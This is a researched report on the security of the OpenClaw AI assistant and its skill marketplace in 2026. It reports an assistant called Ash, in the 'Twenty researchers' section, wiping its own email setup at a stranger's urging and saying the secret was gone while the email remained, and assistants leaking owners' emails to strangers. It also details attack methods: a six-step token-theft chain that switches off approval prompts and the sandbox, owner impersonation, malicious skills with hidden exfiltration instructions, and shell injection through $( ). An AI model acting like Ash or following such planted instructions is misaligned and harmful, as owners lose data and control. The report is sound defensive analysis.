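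An exposed gateway may require a password, so these totals overstate how many installations a stranger could access. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* describes a scan in late January that found nearly a thousand installations with no authentication. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, obtained API keys, Telegram tokens, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could also send messages as the owner and run commands with administrator rights.

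Many of these owners probably did not mean to remove the password. The gateway accepted any connection from its own computer without one, which is sensible when the user is sitting at that computer. But owners who want remote access often install a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it to a service on the same machine. If the proxy was badly configured, every outside request appeared to come from the machine itself, so the gateway let it in.

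An optional iMessage plugin had the same fault. According to GitLab's database of security advisories, it accepted incoming messages from any local connection, even if the password was wrong or missing. A stranger who could reach the proxy could therefore send the assistant fake messages.

### Names as proof of identity

Chat apps create a different problem, because the gateway has to identify people from whatever information the app provides. OpenClaw connects to more than 20 messaging platforms, and CertiK counted more than 60 flaws that let people bypass the lists of permitted senders.

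Telegram gives each account a permanent number, but users can also choose a username, and if they change it, someone else can take the old one. OpenClaw's check could match on the username, so an owner who had permitted a friend might have permitted whoever took the friend's old username. The weakness was milder on Google Chat, where OpenClaw could match on an email address instead of the permanent identifier.

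Using the permanent number helps only if the message really came from Telegram. In an optional mode, Telegram sends messages to a web address that the owner sets up, with a shared secret to show that they are genuine. If the owner had not set a secret, OpenClaw could accept messages without one. Anyone who could reach the address could then give the assistant orders by sending a message with the owner's number in it.

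Other flaws gave people more authority than the owner had intended. If an owner let anybody send the assistant direct messages on Slack, OpenClaw also let all of those people run privileged commands. On iMessage, approving somebody for private conversation could also admit that person in group chats that had a separate approval list. The advisories for these flaws concern versions from early 2026, and each mistake was easy to correct. The number of mistakes is more worrying, because each new chat app has its own rules about names, numbers and groups that the developers can get wrong.

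### CVE-2026-25253

The best-known failure of the login itself required only a visit to a web page. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains the attack. RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer, and the CVE number identifies the flaw in a public catalog.

1. The owner visits the attacker's page. It opens OpenClaw's control page in the background, through a link that contains the address of the attacker's server.
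2. The control page takes this address as the new location of the gateway, saves it and connects without asking the owner.
3. While connecting, it sends the token that gives access to the real gateway. The attacker now has the token.
4. The attacker's page uses the owner's browser to contact the real gateway on the owner's computer.
5. With the token, it turns off requests for the owner's approval and moves commands out of the sandbox.
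6. It runs a command of the attacker's choice on the computer.

The whole sequence takes milliseconds, and the owner does not have to type or approve anything.

The fourth step bypassed the protection of keeping the gateway local. Browsers normally restrict how a website can interact with other addresses, but for WebSockets, which are connections that stay open in both directions, they rely on the receiving program to check which site is connecting. OpenClaw's gateway did not check, so a hostile page could reach it from inside the owner's computer. The advisory in GitLab's database confirms that local-only installations were vulnerable. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a summary of a talk by Steinberger, reports that he dismissed one remote-execution scare because it depended on exposing a token against the project's advice. It is unclear which flaw he meant, but his argument does not apply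 to this one.

The fifth step shows a weakness in putting identity first and scope next. The token opened the same interface where the owner could change the approval and sandbox settings, so attackers who passed the identity check could also remove the limits on scope. They did not need to fool the model, so a more careful one would not have helped.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. The developers fixed it quickly by making the control page require confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which recorded a working demonstration but no actual attacks.

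### 1,309 reports

Security researchers sent the project far more reports than it could easily handle. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project received 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them as genuine and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 unaccounted for. It rejected a larger share of the 109 reports labeled critical, publishing 14 and closing 95.

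Steinberger's examples of bad reports include ones saying that an assistant can run commands, or that someone who already has the token can misuse it. He suspects that AI agents wrote many of the bad reports. He also thinks the attention on OpenClaw encourages people to file frightening reports, because a published flaw in a famous project looks good on a résumé.

The project clearly did receive a great many bad reports, but it used its own trust model to decide which reports were valid. The 746 therefore probably include both nonsense and accurate descriptions of risks that OpenClaw accepts by design. Some of the 535 concern plugins that few people install, and one concerns a script for the project's own developers. Even so, almost five published flaws a day is a lot for a program that holds its owner's passwords. An owner who updated once a month could have been running a version with dozens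 of publicly described flaws, although many would have affected features that were switched off.

### Permissions lost between steps

Trail of Bits, a security firm, later reviewed the code under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program for open-source software. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the program's first week produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says engineers check the findings before maintainers see them, to avoid adding to the flood of bad reports.

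ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own recap, reports that reviewers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, with 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed all those that required action. This is better evidence than a count of unsolicited reports because professionals examined the code and discarded the false alarms. However, OpenAI is not a disinterested sponsor, since it employs Steinberger and helps fund the foundation.

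The review repeatedly found cases in which the requester's permissions did not carry through every step of a request. After the gateway accepts a request, other components execute it, and sometimes a second session takes over part of the job. If the software checks the requester's permissions only at the start, a later component may act with its own, broader permissions.

GitLab's database contains an example from earlier in the year. OpenClaw could give a connected program permission to send messages but not to approve commands. If that program tried to approve a command directly, the gateway refused. But if it sent "/approve" as a chat message, the gateway passed the request to an internal component with full privileges, and the approval went through. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, and it can happen without a language model making a mistake.

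Permissions can also change while a job is running. Suppose a contractor with access to a company's assistant starts a job at noon that will run all afternoon. If the company removes his access at two o'clock, an assistant that checked his permissions only at the start will keep working for him. The reviewers concluded that OpenClaw has to enforce such a change immediately, even on work in progress.

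They also found differences between what the software had checked and what it then did. An earlier flaw in the Mac app, which was still in beta, could mislead even a careful owner in this way. When a link tried to give the assistant an instruction, the app asked for confirmation but displayed only the first 240 characters of the message. If the owner clicked "Run", the app executed all of it. An attacker could fill the visible part with harmless text and blank space, and put the real instruction after it.

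Software can prevent these failures by attaching the original requester's permissions to every step and checking them again just before the action. CertiK similarly recommends that any process an assistant starts inherit limits it cannot change. Developers have to do this on every route through the program, which is difficult in a project that adds features as fast as OpenClaw.

### Twenty researchers and six assistants

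In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many people can talk to an assistant and the model has to work out whom to obey. They ran six OpenClaw assistants on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and gave them email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers tried to make the assistants misbehave.

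The assistants did most of what strangers asked unless the request was obviously harmful. One researcher told an assistant called Ash that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another assistant, Jarvis, refused to reveal the Social Security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the email's contents instead, Jarvis sent everything, including the number and bank details.

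A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, by changing his own Discord display name to "Chris". In a channel where they had already talked, Ash noticed that his permanent user ID was not Chris's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as the owner. He got it to delete its memory and identity files, change its name and give him administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the assistant's instructions. Having the gateway check the ID before passing the message to the model would be safer, because the wording of a message cannot change the result of that check.

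In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server when he asked it to enforce the rules. Protecting the memory file from changes would not have stopped this, because the saved link never changed.

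The most destructive response came after a researcher emailed Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, but after she pressed it and confirmed twice, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Chris had to reinstall the mail software.

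The assistants resisted many other attacks. One refused more than a dozen variations of fake administrator tags, as well as commands hidden in encoded text and in an image. Another researcher could not get an assistant to forge the sender of an email. As in Varonis's phishing tests, the assistants did better against attacks that looked like hacking than against ordinary requests from the wrong person.

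The study cannot show how often such failures happen, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded by using a new channel.

Steinberger objected that the team had disabled guardrails, given the assistants broad shell access and left sandboxing off, then presented the results "as if this is what users get out of the box". He has a point, because Shapira and colleagues disclosed the unrestricted shell access and, in some cases, administrator rights in the first version of the paper, but did not say that these differed from the defaults. They added this in a revised version and acknowledged that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people access to channels such as Discord. They now describe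 the setup as a "homebrewed" system for many users.

The missing guardrails do not explain all the failures, though. To leak emails, an assistant needs access to a mailbox and a way to reply, and most owners who want help with email will grant both. OpenClaw's normal design also lets an assistant edit its own memory and identity files. Wiping the email setup did require the shell, but the request arrived by email, and closing an assistant's Discord channel does not stop strangers from emailing it.

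The defaults have also moved closer to the conditions of the experiment. In February, depthfirst wrote that OpenClaw asked the owner before running dangerous commands by default. OpenClaw's documentation now says that, for a single trusted owner, commands run on the computer without approval prompts by default, and that this is intentional. The sandbox is also off unless the owner enables it. An ordinary installation still doesn't have administrator rights as standard, so it is safer than the ones in the study, but by less than Steinberger suggests.

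The paper is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that only its owner can contact, but strong evidence against letting the model decide who is in charge, which OpenClaw's own trust model also advises against.

### Shared sessions in version 2.0

But people want to share assistants. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* warned that OpenClaw's default of putting all conversations into one context was fine for one person but dangerous for an organization, because one user's conversation history, files and API keys could become visible to another.

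OpenClaw 2.0 makes it easier for several trusted people to share an assistant. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes features that let them all operate it and see who started a session and who is watching it. The developers call these "usability features, not security boundaries".

Naming an owner for a session mainly records who is responsible for the work. According to OpenClaw, it does not give the new owner more access or take away anyone else's, but it does change whose personal instructions the assistant reads. If Anna owns a session and Ben sends the next message, the assistant follows Anna's instructions but acts with Ben's identity and privileges. The developers warn users not to put secrets in their personal instructions.

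Teams can also give members named roles that limit what their connections may do. The developers call these roles guardrails for collaboration and do not promise that they will keep hostile users apart. By default, an assistant with tools and no sandbox can read, search and send messages to every session on its gateway, including other people's.

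## What can an installed skill do, and how often is one dangerous?

The gateway checks who sends an assistant a message, but not who wrote the assistant's skills. When an owner installs a stranger's skill, the assistant loads the stranger's instructions in later sessions along with its memory and identity files, so the stranger never has to contact the assistant.

### Scripts and written instructions

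An attacker can put the harmful part of a skill in a script or in the written instructions. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a skill called math-calculator that offered to do arithmetic, but its script also opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarizing spreadsheets whose instructions end by telling the assistant to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. That skill needs no code of its own, because the assistant uploads the file with its existing tools.

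The model reads a skill's instructions but not the code in its scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills load in the standard format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. At startup, the assistant loads only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to fit a description, the model reads the full SKILL.md. If the instructions call for a script, the assistant runs it and the model receives only the output. A careful model can therefore refuse a suspicious instruction, but it has little reason to suspect a script that returns the right answer. This is why a better model gave so little protection against hidden scripts in the experiments by Wang, Tu and colleagues.

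A skill's author writes the description that the model uses to choose the skill. An attacker can word this description to match requests that involve the most valuable data.

Some malicious skills do their advertised job but also steal data. Liu, Chen and colleagues found an email skill that sent the attacker a blind copy of every message. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill in which one configuration line routed the owner's financial queries, and any login tokens in them, through the attacker's server. Other skills in the same collection intercepted everything the owner wrote to the assistant or planted more hidden skills.

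### Why a skill gets the assistant's access

A skill can use the assistant's access without breaking into anything, because its scripts normally run under the same login as the assistant and its written instructions make the model use tools it already has. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill creates no new privileges but lets the skill's author direct the ones the assistant already holds. Even a skill for checking the weather can read the owner's mail and run commands if the assistant can.

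Li, Wu and colleagues contrast skills with the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A plugin ran on its maker's server and could perform only the operations in a published list. OpenAI also reviewed plugins before listing them. Skills are easier to write and can do far more, but the standard does not require a list of what they will access.

The skill format has an optional field where authors can list the tools a skill uses. In at least one major assistant, listing a tool there removes its confirmation prompts but doesn't stop the skill from using other tools. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any tools, and 457 of those declared less than their files could do.

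The owner usually approves a skill once, and that approval covers everything it does afterwards. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger with a skill presented as a GIF maker, which under that same approval also downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts the victim's files for ransom. The approval still applies if the skill is later changed, because it is tied to the skill's name and not to a particular version of its contents.

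An attacker may be able to make an installed skill dangerous without changing its files. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill that sent assistants to an outside documentation page for instructions. After the skill had passed review and people had installed it, the researchers put the attack on that page. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents, and that every scanner they had tried on the skill had found nothing wrong.

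Legitimate skills are sometimes built in the same way. In a Snyk report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined the skill for Moltbook, a social network for assistants. The skill contained instructions for each assistant to check the site regularly for a new version and replace the existing instructions with whatever it found. Moltbook's operator, or anyone who took over the site, could therefore have given new instructions to every assistant with the skill.

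### Assistants that install their own skills

Agents can install skills as well as their owners can. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawHub as a way for agents to discover and select tools automatically, depending on the task. Alex, an OpenClaw assistant that worked for Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, narrates the company's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). Alex had been regularly fetching new skills from ClawHub before either it or Yomtov asked whether anyone vetted them.

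A company blog written in an assistant's voice shows that at least one owner, a security researcher, had let an assistant install its own skills, but it is weak evidence of how common this is. When an assistant installs its own skills, the model chooses whose code runs on the computer, based largely on a description that the code's author wrote.

Self-installation could also make prompt injection worse. If an assistant installed a particular skill because of instructions in an email, the effect would last, much like that of a poisoned memory.

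### The ClawHavoc campaign

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. The report dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Koi disclosed the attack the next day and named the main campaign ClawHavoc.

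The malicious skills looked professional. Many had 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which Antiy CERT suspects the attackers generated with AI. The trap was usually in a section headed "Prerequisites", where the attackers claimed that the skill needed a helper program.

The Windows instructions were to download a compressed file, open it with a supplied password and run the program inside. The password kept antivirus software from scanning the file's contents. According to Koi, the program recorded keystrokes and could capture passwords and API keys.

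On a Mac, the instructions included a command to paste into the Terminal, the window for typing commands to the operating system. Part of the command was encoded, so it was hard to see that the command downloaded a program from the attackers' server. That program was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It displayed a fake prompt for the computer's password, then collected saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents, keys for logging in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

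The attackers disguised their skills as tools that would attract people with something to steal. Koi's first audit found 111 skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 17 as connections to Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 had names like "clawhubb" to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own program. By mid-February, the campaign included fake security scanners.

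Most of ClawHavoc was therefore ordinary malware that used a skill's page as bait. The attackers did not need to fool a model or find a flaw in OpenClaw, and a sandbox around the assistant would not have protected an owner who pasted the command into the Terminal himself. Antiy CERT suggests the trick worked because people who try new AI tools are used to complicated installations. An assistant with shell access could also have followed the instructions for its owner.

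Koi found six other malicious skills that used different methods, and three of these attacked without a fake prerequisite. Two offered a working search of Polymarket, a betting site, but contained a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone searched. The third, rankaj, posed as a weather assistant. When the owner used it, it read the file where OpenClaw kept its API keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

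These three were unusual. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite.

An advisory on GitHub stated by 3 February that the malicious skills had been removed by hand, but Antiy CERT found 60 still available two days later. Those 60 had 14,285 downloads in total. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because automated copying inflates it and a person who downloaded a skill may not have followed its instructions.

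### Why the ClawHub counts differ

Security companies published very different totals for ClawHub within about two weeks.

| Date (2026) | Source | Malicious skills | What it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of its audit |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | ClawHub's upload history, including skills since removed |
| 5 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | A historical copy of ClawHub, counting only cases they had confirmed by hand |
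| 16 February | Koi | 824 | A catalogue that had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

By Koi's counts, malicious skills made up 11.9% of the catalogue at the start of February and at most 7.7% in the middle of the month. The share fell even though Koi found more than twice as many malicious skills the second time, because the catalogue had nearly quadrupled.

Antiy CERT's total is larger than Koi's later one because it includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Dividing that total by the 3,498 skills that remained on the site would be wrong, since most of the malicious ones were no longer there. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found a critical problem in 534, but did not have time to check them all by hand. Snyk counted each skill once, however many versions it had, whereas Antiy CERT may have counted versions separately, which would explain some of the gap.

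Later writers sometimes combined these figures incorrectly. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's statement that ClawHavoc planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. That percentage would be right for a catalogue of about 4,000, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills when Koi's count reached 824. The 20% probably comes from dividing the later count by an earlier catalogue size.

Even the correct percentages are a poor guide to an owner's risk, because a few attackers uploaded the same thing many times. Two accounts were responsible for 90% of Antiy CERT's total. Yang, Ying and colleagues removed copies from the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* and were left with 193 distinct ones, of which they judged 148 to be clearly malicious. If an attacker uploads 300 copies of a fake wallet tracker, the percentage rises sharply, but someone looking for a calendar skill is hardly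 more likely to install a malicious one.

### How common are malicious skills elsewhere?

Studies of other marketplaces have produced figures from about 0.1% to 26.1%, mostly because they counted different things.

The highest figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected skills from two other catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, and their software found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They used this word for deliberate attacks, careless code and anything that could be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as asking for more permissions than necessary, and their software could not reliably tell these apart. For example, it flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, partly because such skills are supposed to do things that look like attacks. More serious patterns, which the researchers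 thought strongly suggested malice, appeared in 5.2% of skills.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used a much stricter test on 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues in January 2026. They first searched for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287 skills. They ran each of these in a sandbox with fake passwords and watched for signs of an attack, such as sending the passwords to an outside server. Two researchers then examined the 762 skills that showed such signs and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. More than half of the 157 came from one attacker.

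This method can miss attacks because the researchers stopped each run after 60 seconds, and an attacker can wait longer than that. When they checked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% of those were missed attacks. At that rate, there would be about 80 more.

But the 157 also appear to include some false alarms. Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed them in November 2026, judging each author's intent separately from the harm the skill could do. They classified only 95 as malicious, about 0.1% of the original collection. They judged 34 to be harmless, and the other 28 were either risky skills with a legitimate purpose or skills whose intent they could not determine. The catalogues had removed all 157 after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them, and those researchers took the removals as confirmation that the skills were malicious. The removals are weak evidence, because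 a catalogue loses little by deleting an obscure skill that someone has called malicious.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate from a broader search. Its detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven catalogues, and a manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, or about 0.3% of the total. Almost nine in ten of the malicious skills involved data theft. The 0.3% figure also excludes any attacks the detector missed.

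The October 2026 profile by Pandey and colleagues covers 6,309 skills that they scanned in July and August. An AI model classified 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious, 5.4% in total. This does not show that attacks had become fifty times more common since January. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were hacking tools openly offered as such, and the researchers had not finished checking the model's classifications by hand. They also left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, so the figure does not describe a whole marketplace.

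The study's more useful finding is that seven in ten skills had at least one powerful capability. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could access credentials. Among the skills that the model classified as benign, 1,306 had high or critical exposure, about four times as many as had a threat verdict at those levels. Most of these capabilities are there for good reasons, but an attacker could exploit them through a mistake by the skill's author or a malicious email.

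The best estimate is therefore that researchers could confirm one to three in every thousand skills in the large catalogues as malicious in early 2026. On ClawHub at the height of the campaign, the figure was closer to one in eight listings. Neither rate measures how many people are affected, because one popular malicious skill can affect more people than hundreds of unpopular ones. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a malicious skill on another catalogue, skills.sh, that accumulated more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 and stole cloud credentials and login keys. The catalogue and other hosts removed it within twelve hours of a report, but this did not delete the copies already on people's machines.

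### Mistakes by honest authors

A skill that isn't malicious can still contain a mistake that an attacker could exploit. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They assumed that the attacker could not change the skill and controlled only something the assistant would read, such as an email or a web page.

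The researchers first examined dependencies, the ready-made packages of other people's code that a script uses. Only 3,128 skills specified their dependencies well enough to check. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) used at least one package version with a publicly known flaw. That is 3.2% of all skills on ClawHub, more than half of which contain no code. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the skill was published, often for almost two years, and a corrected version nearly always existed. Six months later, skill authors had upgraded or removed the flawed package in only 1.7% of cases.

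Text from an attacker could reach the flawed code in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. Many of the others listed a flawed package but never used it, or used a different part of it. Some flaws could only crash a server, which a skill on someone's laptop doesn't run. Of the 47, 15 would leak a password only if the computer had a particular file of saved logins.

Mistakes in skill authors' own code were rarer but much easier to exploit. The researchers reviewed 848 suspicious skills by hand and confirmed 315 in which text supplied by the assistant could run as a command. One of these, vibe-reading, sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asks it to write a small program for finding the chapters, and then runs whatever code the model returns. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book that makes the model add harmful code to the program. In a test without a live assistant,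 the researchers exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skill authors' own code and none of 14 flaws in dependencies.

Honest authors also ask for risky installations. Li, Guo and colleagues estimate that about 910 skills had genuine instructions of this kind in SKILL.md, such as a command to download a script and run it immediately. This helps explain why ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites did not stand out.

The researchers then tested 200 of the suspicious skills with a live agent running GPT-4o-mini. They put a harmless test command in the outside material the agent had to read. The agent ran the command with 97 of the skills (48.5%), but in 95 of those cases the command ran in the agent's own shell before the skill had started.

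This happens because a shell runs any command inside `$( )` before it runs the rest of the line. Suppose a travel skill needs the name of a city, and an attacker's email gives the destination as `$(command)`. When the assistant copies this into the line that starts the skill, the shell runs the attacker's command and then starts the skill. The attack works even if the skill's own code has no flaw. The researchers examined the code of the 97 skills and found no exploitable flaw in 56 of them.

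To confirm the cause, they repeated the 97 successful attacks with the shell, and 92 worked again. They then replaced the shell with a tool that starts a program and passes it the text unchanged, so `$(command)` is treated as a city name instead of being run by the shell. Only 10 attacks worked this time, and all 10 exploited a real flaw in the skill's own code. That is 5.0% of the 200 skills.

For marketplace operators, a warning about an outdated dependency therefore deserves much less attention than a flaw in the author's own script. Otherwise, they would send over a thousand warnings about flaws that an attacker mostly cannot reach. Assistant developers can do more, because changing how their software starts skills would have stopped most of these attacks even if no author had fixed anything. This change would not stop every attack through the shell. If the assistant still has a general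 tool for running commands, an attacker can try to persuade it by email to run one directly.

The exact rates are weak evidence about an OpenClaw installation today. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the larger GPT-4o, which the researchers tried on five skills, refused text that was obviously code. It gave less protection when the attack looked like an ordinary value, such as a web address. The researchers also sampled only skills that their software had already flagged, so 48.5% is not the share of ClawHub that an attacker could exploit. The 5.0% may be too low, since another 18 skills failed only because a required package was missing from the test machine. But any assistant that pastes a stranger's text into a shell command without checking it has the same weakness, whichever skills its owner installs.

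## Can a marketplace screen out dangerous skills?

Few owners will read every script before installing a skill, so it makes sense for the marketplace to inspect each skill once for everyone. Not all marketplaces do. Yang, Ying and colleagues list scanners on ClawHub, skills.sh and skillmd.com, but none on skills.rest or on SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

### ClawHub's checks

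In February 2026, after the ClawHavoc attack, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal also had an AI model review each skill. According to The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub approved skills that this review judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned active skills daily, in case a harmless one had changed. The maintainers cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet". *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes skills that evaded the scanners and were designed to steal passwords or commit financial fraud through the assistant.

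ClawHub now holds back each new release until its checks are complete. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, nobody can find or install the release in the meantime, and ClawHub does not publish it if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time.

The late November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists two outside scanners: SkillSpector, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and A.I.G, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, weighs their findings along with the skill's files, its declared permissions and the publisher's description of the skill. VirusTotal was listed in July but no longer is. In November, A.I.G could not inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub was rejecting every skill that contained any until Tencent fixed the problem.

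The owner sees two labels, a status and a risk level. The status, such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, is advice on how to react. The risk level describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A skill that posts to the owner's social media accounts might get "Review" and "Medium" even if nothing is wrong with it. OpenClaw tells owners that even a Pass doesn't guarantee a skill is safe.

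### Rules, signatures and language models

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for patterns its developers specified, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. It is fast and gives the same answer every time. But it misses attacks that no rule covers, and it can match harmless text. One scanner that Yang and colleagues tested flagged an ordinary JavaScript function as dangerous.

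Rules also work poorly against attacks written in plain English. In one of the researchers' test collections, where the attacks were written mostly in ordinary sentences, Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills using rules alone and 96.8% with a language model added.

A malware-signature scanner compares files with known malicious ones and checks the reputation of the web addresses they contain. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy such scanners. This works well when criminals reuse a known program, but it reveals little about a new skill whose instructions quietly request too much access.

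A language-model scanner reads a skill's instructions and code and judges whether they fit the skill's stated purpose, so it can catch an upload described as a "validation step". But the scanner is exposed to some of the same tricks as the assistant, because it also reads text that the attacker wrote.

Some scanners combine rules with a language model, and how they combine them affects which mistakes they make. In skill-scanner, the model can add warnings but cannot remove the rules' warnings, so it can only increase false alarms. SkillSpector's model reviews the warnings and discards those it rates as unconvincing. This often reduced false alarms, but in 109 test results it let through a malicious skill that the rules alone would have blocked.

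Yang and colleagues estimated that one language-model scan costs between $0.0004 and $0.55, depending on the scanner and model. The more expensive scans were not more accurate, so cost does not explain the scanners' weaknesses.

### When a skill asks for a password

A skill that manages an owner's tasks in Todoist, a to-do app, must read her Todoist API key from her computer and send it over the internet. The fake weather skill rankaj did the same with the keys it stole. The attack differs from the useful skill in which keys it takes, who receives them, and whether the owner would expect it.

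Scanners often miss this distinction. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms and traced 36% to skills that used credentials, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its owner, because the skill sent an API key to the ClawCall service. ClawCall had issued that key, so this was an ordinary login.

ClawHub tries to screen out dangerous skills by checking whether each skill discloses its access and needs that access for its stated purpose. OpenClaw's *Skill format* tells authors to list the credentials and programs a skill needs. If a skill's code uses a Todoist key that its author did not list, ClawHub reports a mismatch.

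This test works on a weather skill that reads every API key on the computer. It is less useful against the malicious email skill that sent its author a blind copy of every message, because an email skill needs access to the mailbox. The attack could be a single extra recipient, which the scanner has to detect among many legitimate actions.

### Scanners that rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner on 67,453 skills listed on ClawHub on 31 May. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own marketplace and, in part, their own scanner.

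At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. These figures overstate the disagreement, because the scanners flagged very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.8% and the rule-based scanner 6.6%, so all three could not have agreed on more than 6.6%. SkillSpector produced 91% of the flags that no other scanner supported. Still, after correcting for chance, the researchers found almost no agreement between any two scanners.

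They argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. ClawScan ultimately judged 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan called suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. This fits their explanation, since VirusTotal looks for malware and SkillSpector mostly for excessive or undisclosed power. If ClawHub no longer uses VirusTotal, it has given up the scanner that agreed most often with its malicious verdicts.

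But this comparison cannot show which scanner was right. An AI model was given the scanners' results and produced nearly all the final verdicts. A scanner may therefore agree with the verdict only because the model relied on that scanner. Two scanners can also disagree because one is wrong.

It can be hard to judge whether a skill is dangerous. ClawScan marked a skill for controlling Roku televisions as suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill was genuine, but it accepted commands through Telegram without clear disclosure or control over who could send them. An owner would want to know about this even though the author meant no harm.

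Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, added human judgment. They collected all 65,175 listings on ClawHub on 22 June, of which 61,990 had usable results from all three scanners: one based on a language model, one based on rules, and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of those 61,990, or 38%.

To find out which results were right, the researchers needed skills whose exact files they could examine. Only 276 listings had results from all three scanners and files that still matched an archive from March. Two people with experience in software security judged a sample of 180 without seeing the scanners' results, discussed their disagreements, and decided that 69 deserved a flag. The researchers weighted the sample's results to represent all 276.

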